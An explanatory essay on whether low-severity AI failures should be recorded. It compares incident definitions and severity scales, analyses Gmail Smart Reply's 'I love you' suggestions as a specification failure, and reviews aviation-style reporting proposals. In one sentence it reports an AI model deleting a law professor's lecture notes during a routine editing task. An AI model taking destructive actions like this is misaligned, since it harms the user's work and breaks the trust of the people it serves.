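# Should Minor Consumer AI Failures Be Tracked, and What Do They Reveal About Serious Ones?

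## What counts as a low-severity AI failure

An AI incident is, roughly, an event in which an AI system plays a part in harming someone or something. These events vary widely in severity. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020) introduced the AI Incident Database (AIID), a public archive of such events, and gave the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX 8 airliner (Incident 3) as one example. *Incident 17* in the same database is about a Gmail feature that kept suggesting "I love you" as a reply where it was out of place. Should a failure that small be recorded, and if so, by whom? Would studying it reveal anything about the causes of failures that kill people? The answers depend a good deal on how terms such as "incident" are defined, and the organisations that track AI failures define them differently.

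### Incidents, issues and near misses

Some of the vocabulary comes from aviation, where an accident involves substantial damage or loss of life, and an incident is an event that substantially raises the risk of an accident. In McGregor's example, a small cockpit fire is an incident if the crew put it out quickly, but an accident if it burns them. The AI field uses "incident" without this distinction, so the term now covers accidents too.

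*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an AI incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" in which an AI system played an important causal role. The database's editors record allegations and do not rule on whether every claim is true. They judge the AI's causal role by asking whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. An AI issue is a harm that has not yet occurred or has not yet been detected. For example, a paper showing that a class of models is vulnerable to a theoretical attack would be an issue.

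In the guide, an event is near harm only if the system helped create a chain of events that could readily have ended in harm, and something outside the system broke the chain. If a robot moves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power, that is near harm. If the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, the event usually isn't near harm, because the built-in safeguard worked. A chatbot's wrong answer that nobody relies on is usually an issue or a plain product error.

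The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that wants regulators in different countries to share one vocabulary, defines incidents differently. *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) reserves "incident" for actual harm: harm to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to any of these is an AI hazard, a category that includes near misses. The AIID counts the robot that a worker stopped in time as an incident, while the OECD would count it as a hazard.

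The OECD definition sets no obvious minimum level of harm. Health includes mental health, and property includes money and an organisation's reputation, so as written the definition covers even a small loss. Perset and Aranda separately define serious incidents, starting at deaths and serious harm, but add that an accumulation of smaller incidents could amount to a serious one. A trivial harm repeated across a very large number of users may not be trivial in total. Governments choose where to set the threshold. The OECD's *Name it to tame it*, a summary of the same work, says the definitions leave each jurisdiction free to decide which incidents and hazards to address.

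### Actual and potential severity

*Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023), written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, uses the example of a self-driving car to show how little may separate a minor event from a serious one. Suppose the car fails to detect a red light when the sun is at a certain angle. The same failure is a "harm event" if the car hits a pedestrian, a "near miss" if the pedestrian jumps out of the way at the last second, and only a "harm issue" if the junction is empty, meaning that harm could plausibly follow in the future.

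It helps to distinguish a failure's actual severity, which is the harm it did, from its potential severity, which is the harm the same failure could do in another setting. On 9 November 2026, according to a notice in the AI Incident Database, an autonomous bus on a passenger trial in Toyooka, Japan, swerved to avoid a large oncoming vehicle and struck a stone wall. Nobody aboard was injured, and the city suspended the service while it looked for the cause. The actual severity was low, but the potential severity was higher because the bus could have seriously injured a pedestrian standing between it and the wall.

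A low-severity failure is one that caused negligible or minor harm, regardless of how severe it could have been. Potential severity can be hard to judge because it depends on which other setting one imagines, and the definitions give no rule for choosing one. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists a college graduation in Arizona where a system for reading out names reportedly skipped some graduates and misannounced others. Serious harm is difficult to imagine in a graduation hall, but easier to imagine if similar software were calling hospital patients for treatment.

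### The CSET severity scale

CSET produced its first taxonomy for the AI Incident Database (AIID) in 2021 and applied it to 100 incidents. Two annotators classified each incident independently. The database's *CSETv0* page gives the definitions and results. The taxonomy has five levels of overall severity, and annotators could also mark a case as unclear.

| Level | Harm that occurred or, above "negligible", nearly occurred | Incidents |
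|---|---|---|
| Negligible | "minor inconvenience or expense, easily remedied" | 46 |
| Minor | Limited damage to property, social stability, the political system or civil liberties | 19 |
| Moderate | Injuries but no deaths, or a material effect on financial, property, social or political interests or civil liberties | 12 |
| Severe | Death or grave injury for a small number of people, or significant disruption of such interests or liberties on at least a regional or national scale | 6 |
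| Critical | Death for many people, or serious disruption of financial, property, social or political interests on a national or global scale | 0 or 1 |
| Unclear | No rating possible | 16 |

The page lists only the five most common labels, which cover 99 of the 100 incidents. "Critical" is not among them, so at most one incident can have been critical. Negligible and minor cases make up 65 of the 99, and nearly four in five of the incidents that the annotators could rate. Requiring at least "moderate" severity would have excluded most of these incidents.

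These hundred incidents are not a representative sample of AI failures. Hoffmann and Frase point out that the AIID draws mainly on English-language news and probably overrepresents newsworthy harms. Failures with no victim are seldom newsworthy, so the true share of negligible failures is presumably higher than 46 in 100, perhaps much higher.

The severity figures also include harm that nearly happened, because the definition of every level above "negligible" has an "or nearly" clause. An event in which a few people almost died can be labelled "severe" even if nobody was hurt. The six incidents labelled severe therefore did not necessarily all cause severe harm. A separate field on the same page records whether harm occurred. It did in 41 incidents, 15 were near misses, and the annotators could not tell in 44. The annotators also recorded deaths in eight incidents, but at most seven incidents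 are labelled severe or critical, so at least one fatal event must have a lower rating or none.

The "or nearly" clause still captures only part of potential severity. It covers the pedestrian who jumped clear but not the car that ran the red light at an empty junction. As the scale is worded, the red-light incident would presumably get the lowest rating, the same as the email suggestions. Anyone looking for early warnings among small failures would want to distinguish that incident from the email suggestions, and a single severity score won't do that.

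At the bottom of the scale, it can also be unclear whether an event was a harm at all. Hoffmann and Frase describe a Scottish football club that installed an AI camera to follow the ball and broadcast its matches. During a game in October 2020, the camera repeatedly mistook a referee's bald head for the ball and missed the action. They write that some people would call this an inconvenience or a disappointment, while others might argue that the fans or the referee suffered emotional distress. CSET's "negligible" level includes minor inconveniences, while the AIID's 2026 guide requires a consequence beyond ordinary inconvenience. Much of the dispute over small failures concerns events that meet the first definition but not the second.

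### Three kinds of record

"Recording" a failure can mean writing it in a company's internal log, entering it in a public archive, or reporting it to a regulator. These differ in who does the work and who can read the result, and each may need a different threshold.

A company can log failures that journalists never hear about, including those it catches before release. Hoffmann and Frase note that the AIID probably underrepresents incidents before deployment because developers rarely publish information about how they build their systems. A company can also define harm for itself. In their example, a vehicle maintenance depot that uses AI to prioritise repairs might reasonably count lost time as harm. Adding an entry to such a log takes little effort, but outsiders learn nothing from it unless the company shares it.

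A public archive lets anyone designing a similar product look up what went wrong before, but someone has to find and check the sources and write the entry. The AI Incident Database has no fixed definition for deciding borderline reports. Its editors accept or reject reports under a set of rules that grows as they meet new cases.

Reporting to a regulator is the most formal of the three. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) describes systems through which companies, users and victims pass information to institutions that are responsible for AI products or oversee them. Those institutions can use the information to spot new risks or check whether safety measures work. The threshold matters more where reporting is compulsory, because a company that fails to report a qualifying incident may have broken the law. The European Union's AI Act, in the version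 that Perset and Aranda reproduce, defines a "serious incident" by outcomes such as a death, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights. A badly chosen email suggestion does not meet this definition. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) proposes 29 shared criteria, seven of them mandatory, as a basis for both compulsory and voluntary reports.

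Someone could consistently want the email suggestion recorded in Google's own log, be unsure whether it belongs in a public archive, and see no reason to report it to a regulator.

Most of the public evidence on small failures comes from three collections. One is the AIID, a project of the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, whose editors build entries from published sources, mostly press reports. Its newest entry in mid-November 2026 was Incident 1828. Atherton counted 148 additions between May and July of that year, and he warned against reading clusters of entries as a measure of how often harm occurs. For instance, a run of cases from Kosovo appeared because he had decided to search the local press.

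The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* contained about 18,935 incidents and hazards in November 2026. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, software gathers clusters of news articles every day, and language models sort them into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to classify 1,600 incidents from the AIID. It scores their severity from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), on a scale that adds numerical criteria to CSET's. The initiative's staff have spot-checked the labels but have not completed a systematic validation.

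The OECD's collection is about ten times the size of the AIID, probably in large part because their methods differ. In November 2026, the OECD's monitor listed as a hazard a forecast that AI could eliminate 800,000 jobs in Germany over 15 years; the AIID's guide normally excludes forecasts that involve no event. The monitor also includes some very small harms. The same week, it listed a case in which Anthropic's Claude deleted a law professor's lecture notes and syllabus during a routine editing task. He got the files back, but the monitor's automated system still labeled the case an "incident", on the ground that the harm had already happened.

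### The positions

There are three positions on what to do with such cases. The first is that small failures should be recorded alongside severe ones, because they are plentiful and may have the same causes. The second is that only serious failures should be recorded, so that limited attention goes to the events that hurt people. Few people openly advocate this view, which is found mostly in legal thresholds and editorial rules. The third is that small failures should get a lighter record, perhaps a few lines or a tally under an existing entry, with full investigation only for those that look like warnings of something worse.

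## The Gmail reply that kept saying "I love you"

Incident 17, the Gmail case, is a good test of these positions because Google publicly explained what went wrong. The feature, Smart Reply, offers up to three short replies to an incoming email, and the user can edit one or send it with a tap. Google launched it in November 2015 in Inbox, an email app separate from the main Gmail app. During development, a prototype suggested "I love you" in response to almost any email.

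### How Smart Reply chose a reply

Kannan, Kurach and colleagues (2016), in *Smart Reply*, set out the design. One neural network decides whether an email should get suggestions at all, and only about 11% do. Newsletters don't, for example, and nor do emails with open-ended questions. A second network ranks the possible replies, which come from a fixed set that Google compiled from common sentences in users' email. For a message o, the system looks for the reply r with the highest value of P(r|o), the estimated probability that someone who received o would answer with r:

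r* = argmax P(r|o)

The network calculates this probability one word at a time. It estimates the probability of the reply's first word given the message, then the second word's probability given the message and the first word, and so on. The product of these numbers is P(r|o). Google trained the network on about 85 million emails and the replies people had sent to them, adjusting it to make those replies as probable as possible.

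This works well when an email strongly suggests a particular answer, but many emails don't. If someone writes only "Here are the photos", many replies would be reasonable. P(r|o) is then close to P(r), the general frequency of the reply across all email, so the top-ranked replies are mostly the most common ones. According to Google Research's *Computer, respond to this email* (2015), these included "Thanks", "Sounds good" and "I love you", and the prototype suggested them when it was unsure. "Unsure" here means that no reply was much more probable than usual.

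Differences in wording probably made the problem worse. When Kannan and colleagues gave the network an email proposing a meeting on Tuesday or Wednesday, the top candidates included "I can do Tuesday.", "I can do Tuesday!" and "How about Tuesday?". These variants split the probability of one underlying answer. "I love you" has fewer variants, so most of its probability stays on a single wording.

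Common replies also do well by the standard Google used in training. As a baseline, Kannan and colleagues ranked the permitted replies by frequency, ignoring the incoming email. The reply the person actually sent was in the top ten 32% of the time, compared with 48% for Smart Reply, which used the email.

### A specification failure

Google Research wrote that the system was "doing exactly what we'd trained it to do". Greg Corrado, one of the Google researchers behind it, later told the journalist Steven Levy that the problem was "an error in what we asked it to do", not a software bug, according to an extract that the Lowy Institute published.

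This is a specification failure, which means the system did what its designers trained or told it to do, but that was not what they wanted. CSET's annotators gave Incident 17 this label in the AI Incident Database. Their taxonomy also includes robustness failures, in which a system operates unsafely because of something in its environment or inputs, and assurance failures, in which people cannot adequately monitor or control the system.

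Google wanted replies that a user would be glad to send, but it trained the network to find replies that people often send. These are usually the same, so the mistake of substituting one for the other is easy to overlook, and designers of far more dangerous systems can make it too. They differed here partly because the training objective did not account for how much harm a bad suggestion could do, even though "I love you" sent to a manager is embarrassing and an out-of-place "Thanks" is harmless. The network also had no information about who was writing to whom. As The New Yorker's *Google's New Autoreply Sounds Great!!!!* (2015) pointed out, it would suggest the same replies to an email from a boss as to one from a long-lost sibling.

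By Google's account, the prototype overused "Thanks" and "Sounds good" for the same reason it overused "I love you". The absurdity of "I love you" revealed the problem. Overuse of the other two would have been much harder to notice, because they are passable answers to many emails.

Kannan and colleagues also found that the network strongly favoured positive replies and gave low scores to negative ones such as "I can't make it". They suspected that this reflected how people write email, since those who want to decline may prefer less direct wording. Without a correction, the feature would often have offered three positive replies. Google added a rule that replaces the third suggestion with a negative reply if at least one of the top two is positive and none of the top three is negative.

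### The fix

To fix the "I love you" problem, Google penalised replies that suit almost any message. Google Research described this as adjusting each reply's likelihood by "some measure of that response's prior probability", meaning how common the reply is regardless of the email it answers. Kannan and colleagues mention only "some light normalization" and give no formula, but they show its effect on replies to "Can you join tomorrow's meeting?". Before the adjustment, "Yes, I'll be there." ranked first and "Yes!" tenth. Afterwards, "Sure, I'll be there." rose from eighth to first, and the more generic "Yes!" and "What time?" dropped out of the top ten.

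A published formula fits Google's description. In October 2015, shortly before Google's post, Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, reported the same problem in chatbots. They had trained a network of the same general kind on film subtitles. Asked "what is your name?", it ranked "I don't know." well above "My name is Robert." They proposed choosing the reply with the highest value of

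log P(r|o) − λ log P(r)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. At λ = 0 this is the original Smart Reply rule. At λ = 1 it is the logarithm of P(r|o) / P(r), which measures how much more likely the message makes the reply than it would otherwise be. Information theorists call this quantity the (pointwise) mutual information between message and reply.

The following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose a colleague asks whether Tuesday works for a meeting. The third reply shows what happens when the penalty is too strong. The logarithms are natural, and the reply with the highest score wins.

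| Reply | Probability given the message | General frequency | Score, λ = 0 | Score, λ = 0.5 | Score, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I love you" | 0.04 | 0.05 | **−3.22** | −1.72 | −0.22 |
| "Tuesday works" | 0.03 | 0.001 | −3.51 | **−0.05** | 3.40 |
| "Tuesday works, I'll bring the printed agenda" | 0.0001 | 0.0000001 | −9.21 | −1.15 | **6.91** |

With no penalty, "I love you" wins narrowly, even though the colleague's question has made it slightly less likely than usual (0.04 against 0.05). The same question has made "Tuesday works" thirty times as likely as usual. Any λ above about 0.07 moves "Tuesday works" ahead of "I love you", and λ = 0.5 puts it first. At λ = 1, however, the reply about the agenda wins. Hardly anyone would send that reply, but it is penalized very little because it is so rare in general.

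Li and colleagues found another side effect. The penalty falls on any common sequence of words, including grammatical ones, so their system sometimes scored ungrammatical replies higher. To address this, they penalised only the first few words. On the film subtitles, the method more than tripled the variety of words in the replies. Smart Reply presumably avoided the grammar problem because its replies came from a fixed list.

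Google later ran into the problem in the table's last column. *Efficient Natural Language Response Suggestion for Smart Reply* (Henderson, Al-Rfou and colleagues, 2017) describes a faster replacement for the original network. Google trained the new system to pick out the real reply to an email from a batch that also contained the replies to other emails. Common replies often appeared in these batches as wrong answers, so training pushed their scores down. In theory, a model trained this way learns the λ = 1 version of the formula, and the new system did suggest replies that were too long and too specific. For "Did you manage to print the document?", it offered "It's printed." and "I have printed it."

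The engineers corrected this by adding a bonus for common replies, α log P(r), which amounts to reducing λ from 1 to 1 − α. The suggestions became "Yes, I did.", "Yes, it's done." and "No, I didn't." Users had clicked on the new system's suggestions 67% as often as on the old system's. This rose to 88% after the change and to 104% after further improvements. Henderson and colleagues set α by experimenting on live traffic. The right penalty depends on what users want to send, which can't be determined from the training emails alone.

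### "Sent from my iPhone"

The prototype had a second fault. In 2018 Ajit Varma, a director of product management at Google, told the Wall Street Journal that the algorithm had identified "Sent from my iPhone" as a popular response to emails. According to the Journal's story, which the technology site 9to5Google quotes, engineers noticed the problem during testing and fixed it before the phrase became a suggestion. The algorithm probably picked the phrase because it is the default signature in the iPhone's email app and so appears constantly in Google's data, according to Business Insider's *Google changed Gmail's Smart Reply after AI kept suggesting I love you* (2018).

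"Sent from my iPhone" also scored well because it was common. But while people do write "I love you" in reply to emails, almost nobody types the signature, because the phone adds it. The network was learning from text that should never have counted as part of a reply. A penalty on common phrases would probably have pushed the signature down the ranking, but deleting signatures from the training data would fix the cause. Google has not said which it did. Someone who saw only the two odd suggestions would have little reason to guess that they needed different fixes.

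### The database entry and Google's account

The AI Incident Database (AIID) entry on Incident 17 correctly identifies the type of failure but is unreliable about when it happened and who noticed it. The entry alleges that Google "developed and deployed" a system that harmed Gmail users. According to a longer description by CSET's annotators, on a test copy of the database, Gmail users gave feedback in 2015 that "I love you" came up too often, and Google then changed its algorithm. The annotators rated the severity "negligible" and could not tell whether the event was a near miss.

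Google's post contradicts this. It is dated 3 November 2015, two days before the launch date given by The New Yorker. It says the fault appeared in an "early prototype" and had already been corrected, so complaints from the public cannot have prompted the correction. Most people who used the ordinary Gmail app on a phone did not yet have Smart Reply. It reached the Gmail apps for Android and iOS only in May 2017, according to the Google announcement that Grossman (2017) reposted in *Save Time with Smart Reply in Gmail*.

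The "users" in the description were most likely Google's own testers. Levy wrote that users noticed the quirk when the team began testing. Alex Gawley, then the product manager for Gmail, told The New Yorker that the team had been puzzled until it realised that "our internal testers are very affectionate" and that people at Google often say "I love you". If so, ordinary testing caught the error before release, and the AIID's current rules probably would not admit it as an incident. Readers who consult the entry to learn how such errors are found could conclude that the public found this one, when a few colleagues trying out a prototype seem to have done so.

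Gawley's explanation differs slightly from Google Research's, which called the phrase very common without mentioning testers. If the phrase was common mainly among Google's staff, unrepresentative data was part of the cause, along with the objective. This is plausible because the researchers could not read users' email for privacy reasons. *Google's New AI Will Reply to Your Emails* (Higginbotham, 2015) reported that they could check the suggested replies only against their own. Both explanations may be true, and the penalty would help either way.

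The errors in the entry probably come from its sources. The entry lists 22 reports, most of them about the launch of Smart Reply or the option to turn it off, and only three of the headlines mention declarations of love. The list includes the launch announcement, *Computer, respond to this email* (Miklós, 2015), but not the Google Research post with the same title, which explains the "I love you" replies. One early article on the list, from the Escapist, did say the fault was in the prototype, as the AI Incident Database's archived text shows.

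Several later articles change the Wall Street Journal's story when they retell it. In the Daily Mail's *Google tweaked its Smart Reply feature* (2018), the prototype actually begins suggesting "Sent from my iPhone". Digital Trends' *Smart Reply Not Smart Enough?* (2018) mentions both phrases alongside user complaints about "early iterations" of the feature, which may be how the complaints got into CSET's description. Trusted Reviews' *You can turn off Gmail's creepy Smart Replies on desktop too* (2018) uses the present tense to describe people seeing both phrases, but it names no one who saw them, so it is weak evidence that either error continued after launch.

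The dates and labels are also inconsistent. The entry dates the incident to 3 November 2015, which is when Google published its post, not when any failure occurred. A second set of annotations on the same page gives the date as 3 November 2017, marked as an estimate. Software also labelled the incident using a taxonomy from MIT. The current labels give the timing as "pre-deployment", which fits Google's account but not the allegation at the top of the page. They give the type of risk as "overreliance and unsafe use", although there is no sign that anyone relied on the suggestions. On another test copy of the AI Incident Database, the labels were "post-deployment" and "lack of capability or robustness". A researcher counting incidents by timing or type would have classified this one differently depending on which copy they used.

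None of this undermines Google's explanation of the mechanism, which Li and colleagues' work independently supports. *Why are Sequence-to-Sequence Models So Dull?* (2018), a later paper on chatbots, also treats an improper objective as one cause of repetitive replies. But Google published no figures on how often the phrase appeared, and one well-explained anecdote cannot show how many small failures have causes this clear.

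The phrase turned up again in Reply, an experimental Google app that suggested answers in messaging services such as Slack. Google ended the app in 2018. A journalist who had tested it found that it tended to offer "I love you" as the third suggestion regardless of context, according to The Verge's *Google ends support for Reply, which added smart replies to third-party apps* (2018). The AIID files that article under Incident 17. The article does not explain why the phrase appeared, and the suggestion alone does not show whether Google had repeated its old mistake or made a new one.

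## The case for recording small failures

Severe AI accidents are rare, and learning only from them means waiting for people to get hurt. This is the main reason some researchers also want to record smaller failures. Most of them are interested in near misses or in minor faults that happen often, and few have consumer features such as email suggestions in mind.

Kris Shrishak, who works on technology policy at the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, objects that existing catalogues of AI incidents depend on media reports, which do not prevent incidents. He wants the organisations that build and use AI to report near misses, so that others can learn how they avoided something worse. In *AI Incident Collection*, an explainer for CSET, Frase and Dixon want data on small, frequent problems as well as severe, rare ones. They expect reports of lesser incidents to push companies towards prevention,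 but would set different rules for different events. For example, nobody would have to report a robot vacuum cleaner stuck on the stairs, but a rule might require reports of every AI incident in law enforcement, however slight.

Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim reviewed reporting systems in nine American industries for *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. They consider near misses valuable data and suggest that companies may want to set a lower threshold for reports from their own users than a national system would. They did not attempt a full cost-benefit analysis.

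Sean McGregor, the AIID's founder, stated his aim of preventing repeated failures in the title of his 2020 paper. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025), he also argues that without good government statistics, the public will blame even the most responsible company for harm done by the least responsible one. He thinks customers trust aviation because the government counts accidents and knows how safe flying is per mile. This is an argument for counting accidents completely, so it supports recording small failures only indirectly.

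### The premises

Put together, the case rests on five premises:

1. Small failures are far more numerous than severe ones.
2. Engineers can study them before anyone gets hurt.
3. Some patterns show only across many cases.
4. People report more freely when nobody came to harm.
5. A shared record stops one company from repeating another's mistake.

The evidence on how often minor failures occur relative to serious ones comes mostly from medicine. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which less than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm and 82% caused none. They also cite an estimate that near misses happen up to 300 times as often as harmful events. They extend these proportions to AI only conditionally.

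By contrast, CSET's annotators found fewer near misses than harmful events in their sample of the AIID. At 300 to 1, the 41 harmful events they counted would have come with as many as 12,300 near misses. AI may have a very different ratio, but an archive built from news stories would leave out most near misses anyway, as Shrishak's objection implies.

A plane crash illustrates how valuable studying a near miss can be. On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an air traffic control clearance while approaching Dulles airport near Washington. They descended too early and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), investigators found that another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots,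 but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

This example is very favourable to the case for recording small failures, because the two events had the same cause and it was obvious how bad the earlier one could have been. It strongly supports recording near misses that could have been severe, but it gives much less reason to record failures like a camera mistaking a bald head for a football.

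The usual justification for a database is that it reveals patterns. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025), a paper on the AIID, says systematic cataloguing makes it possible to identify recurring failure modes. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, similarly told Bloomberg Government that companies can investigate the root cause of incidents when they can see several together.

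A reporting threshold can hide such patterns. Frase and Dixon give the example of American banks, which must file a report on any transaction involving more than $10,000. Criminals found ways to move money without triggering a report, so lawmakers later added a second, looser report for suspicious activity, with room for free text. It is harder to analyse but much better at catching new kinds of crime. Unlike these crimes, AI faults aren't designed to evade a threshold, but companies might try to stay under one. Some American states exempted encrypted data from their rules on reporting data breaches, and Wei and Heim cite research showing that companies then did not report breaches in which the thieves had also taken the encryption key. Consumer complaints about breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed the loophole.

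The claim that people report more freely when nobody came to harm has weaker support. Fear of liability discourages reporting. In one survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to file reports if courts could not obtain them. But this is evidence about legal protection, and the absence of a victim may not have the same effect by itself. The longer version of *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* adds that fear of reprisal persists even in anonymous systems. It does seem easier for regulators to promise not to punish someone when nobody was injured. Even then, many incidents may go unreported, since CSET found that voluntary reporting in healthcare had missed incidents.

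AI companies often build similar systems, so a flaw in one is likely to exist in others. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, a researcher who finds a flaw might want to tell a dozen organisations, but filling in all their forms could take a day or more. Companies also have little reason to volunteer their own failures. Brundage and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that the company sharing an incident suffers any harm, such as bad publicity, while everyone else gets the benefit. They proposed that a neutral third party gather incidents under non-disclosure agreements and remove the companies' names. Stein-Perlman, Lodemann and colleagues reproduce this proposal in a collection of sources on incident reporting, which also includes a 2023 survey in which 49 of 51 respondents agreed that leading AI labs should report accidents and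 near misses to governments and to one another.

### Which premises need the common-cause hypothesis

The common-cause hypothesis holds that minor and major accidents have the same underlying causes, but it is disputed. If it is false for AI, engineers could study thousands of small failures, cheaply and with nobody hurt, and still not learn how to prevent the rare severe ones.

The case for recording small failures needs only a weaker version of the hypothesis, that some small failures share a cause with severe ones and that someone can identify those failures. Wei and Heim cite work suggesting that reducing near misses can also reduce harmful events. Shared causes could explain this, but so could a general improvement in safety.

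Even if small failures reveal nothing about serious ones, a company that reads about another's small failure can avoid repeating it. The benefit may be modest, but reading about the failure takes little effort.

Patterns of minor failures can matter even if they don't help predict serious ones. Suppose that software for reading out names at graduations misreads one student's name. That is a nuisance. If it mainly misreads names from one language, it is treating a group of people worse than others, and only a tally of cases would reveal this. Using the same tally to warn of a fatal accident does require the hypothesis that minor failures help predict serious ones.

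Willingness to report affects how many reports arrive, but it doesn't depend on what causes severe accidents. Even many candid reports do little to prevent disasters if they are about unrelated problems.

### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

These authors most often cite the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which the United States set up after the TWA crash, as a model. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, pays for it, but the space agency NASA has run it since it opened in April 1976. The FAA chose NASA because pilots would be reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that can suspend their licences. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) and NASA's own descriptions explain how the system works.

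1. **Someone files a report.** Anyone may do so, but most reports come from pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and dispatchers. Reporting is voluntary and takes about half an hour. The event can be as small as the reporter likes.
2. **NASA screens it.** Staff send reports of crimes to the Department of Justice and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes. These reports keep the reporter's name and get no protection.
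3. **NASA returns the reporter's identity.** Each form has a strip with the reporter's details. An analyst can use it to ask questions, after which NASA stamps it with the time and sends it back as proof of filing. NASA keeps no copy.
4. **Analysts remove other identifying details.** They delete anything that could reveal the reporter or other people named in the report.
5. **Analysts study the event.** They are retired controllers and mechanics and active or retired pilots. NASA bars them from ongoing employment with the FAA or an airline.
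6. **NASA sends out what it has learned.** If a report points to a hazard, NASA sends an alert to an organisation that can correct it. It also publishes selected reports in a searchable database and a monthly newsletter.

The reporter gets two kinds of protection. The FAA may not use the report, or anything derived from it, to punish anyone, except in cases involving crimes or accidents. If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, it can still record it, but it will not impose a fine or suspend a licence if the violation was inadvertent and did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. To qualify, the person must also have had no FAA violation in the previous five years and have sent NASA a report within ten days of the event or of becoming aware of it. Controllers come under a separate programme.

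NASA now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million in total. It has issued about 8,150 alerts, or roughly one for every 280 reports. In February 2026 it received 8,846 reports, including 4,695 from airline and air-taxi pilots, and issued 36 alerts. NASA's *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing that justifies the programme's paperwork, puts the cost of processing at about $3 million a year. With about 126,000 aviation reports expected annually, that is about $24 per report.

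ASRS began as a way for individuals to bypass their employers and the regulator, but the same filing shows that about 85% of its reports now come through airlines' internal systems. An AI version might likewise depend more on companies' internal logs than on a public form.

Because ASRS excludes accidents, almost all its reports describe events in which little or nothing happened. NASA credits it with contributing to several major changes, including the "sterile cockpit" rule of 1981, which bans non-essential activity at critical stages of a flight. NASA is describing its own programme, though, and it acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents the reports have prevented. ASRS also can't supply the per-mile safety figures that McGregor admires. Voluntary reports suffer from underreporting and selection bias, as Frase and Dixon note, so a rise in reports may mean only that more people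 are filing them.

### How well the analogy fits AI

Consumer AI lacks several things that make ASRS work. Pilots are trained to know what should have happened, so they can usually recognise and describe an error, whereas a person using an email app may not know whether an odd suggestion is a fault, a joke or a setting. Pilots also value the promise of leniency because they have a licence to protect, but an email user has nothing to fear from a regulator and so gains nothing from immunity. In AI, companies are usually the ones that need reassurance. They worry about lawsuits and competitors, and a waiver designed for individual pilots doesn't address either.

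Software can record its own behaviour, and CSET recommends exploring automated collection of technical data from AI incidents. A log could capture failures that no user would bother to report, although someone would still have to decide which entries were failures.

Aviation is also a single industry. A confusing approach procedure at one airport affects the crews who fly there, and NASA knows whom to alert. Wei and Heim expect harms from general-purpose AI to cut across industries and involve many more actors. They also point out that AI developers have been reluctant to share technical information others would need to learn from a failure.

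The American railways provide a more direct test, because NASA also runs a system for them as a neutral host, the Confidential Close Call Reporting System, with nearly identical forms and similar protections for reporters. Yet Wei and Heim report that only 23 of some 800 railway companies took part, and some withdrew because they thought it ineffective. A trusted host and a promise of confidentiality were evidently not enough to persuade most companies to join. NASA expected about 4,000 railway reports a year, at a similar annual cost of about $3 million, or some $750 per report.

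Ordinary users probably wouldn't report to a central body either. The longer version of *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites a European Commission poll of consumers who had problems with products. These consumers told the retailer or service provider 81% of the time, the manufacturer 26% of the time and a government agency only 10% of the time. The company that provides the service is therefore the natural place to collect reports of small consumer failures. Wei and Heim found that not all AI developers had a channel for such reports.

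### Proposals for voluntary reporting in AI

Shrishak's proposal follows ASRS closely. As Stein-Perlman and colleagues quote it, reporting would be voluntary, confidential and simple, and reporters would get limited immunity from fines. A trusted third party would keep the database and give each reporter proof of submission. Shrishak wants regulators to back it because he thinks privately run databases cannot give companies enough incentive to report their near misses.

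Several American groups have since proposed systems for collecting such reports. In January 2025, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025), which recommended a confidential hub at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that sets technical standards but doesn't regulate companies. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a similar voluntary hub, modelled partly on ASRS. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also cites ASRS and calls a system for reporting adverse events a critical first step towards judging regulation by evidence. According to Bloomberg Government, the Future Society called in December 2025 for a national database with compulsory reports of the gravest events, such as deaths, and voluntary reports of near misses and operational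 failures.

In Europe the debate has centred on improving compulsory reporting. *Beyond Training* (2026) summarises Chatzipanagiotis's argument that the EU's AI Act should separate reporting from liability and set up independent investigators, as aviation does.

The most developed industry plan is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 120 organisations including the chipmaker Nvidia, published a draft on 4 August 2026. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* describes a way for organisations to learn confidentially from AI security incidents and near misses. The draft sets deadlines, such as 72 hours for notifying customers, according to Cybersecurity Dive. It also provides for independent governance, so that no single vendor can control the findings.

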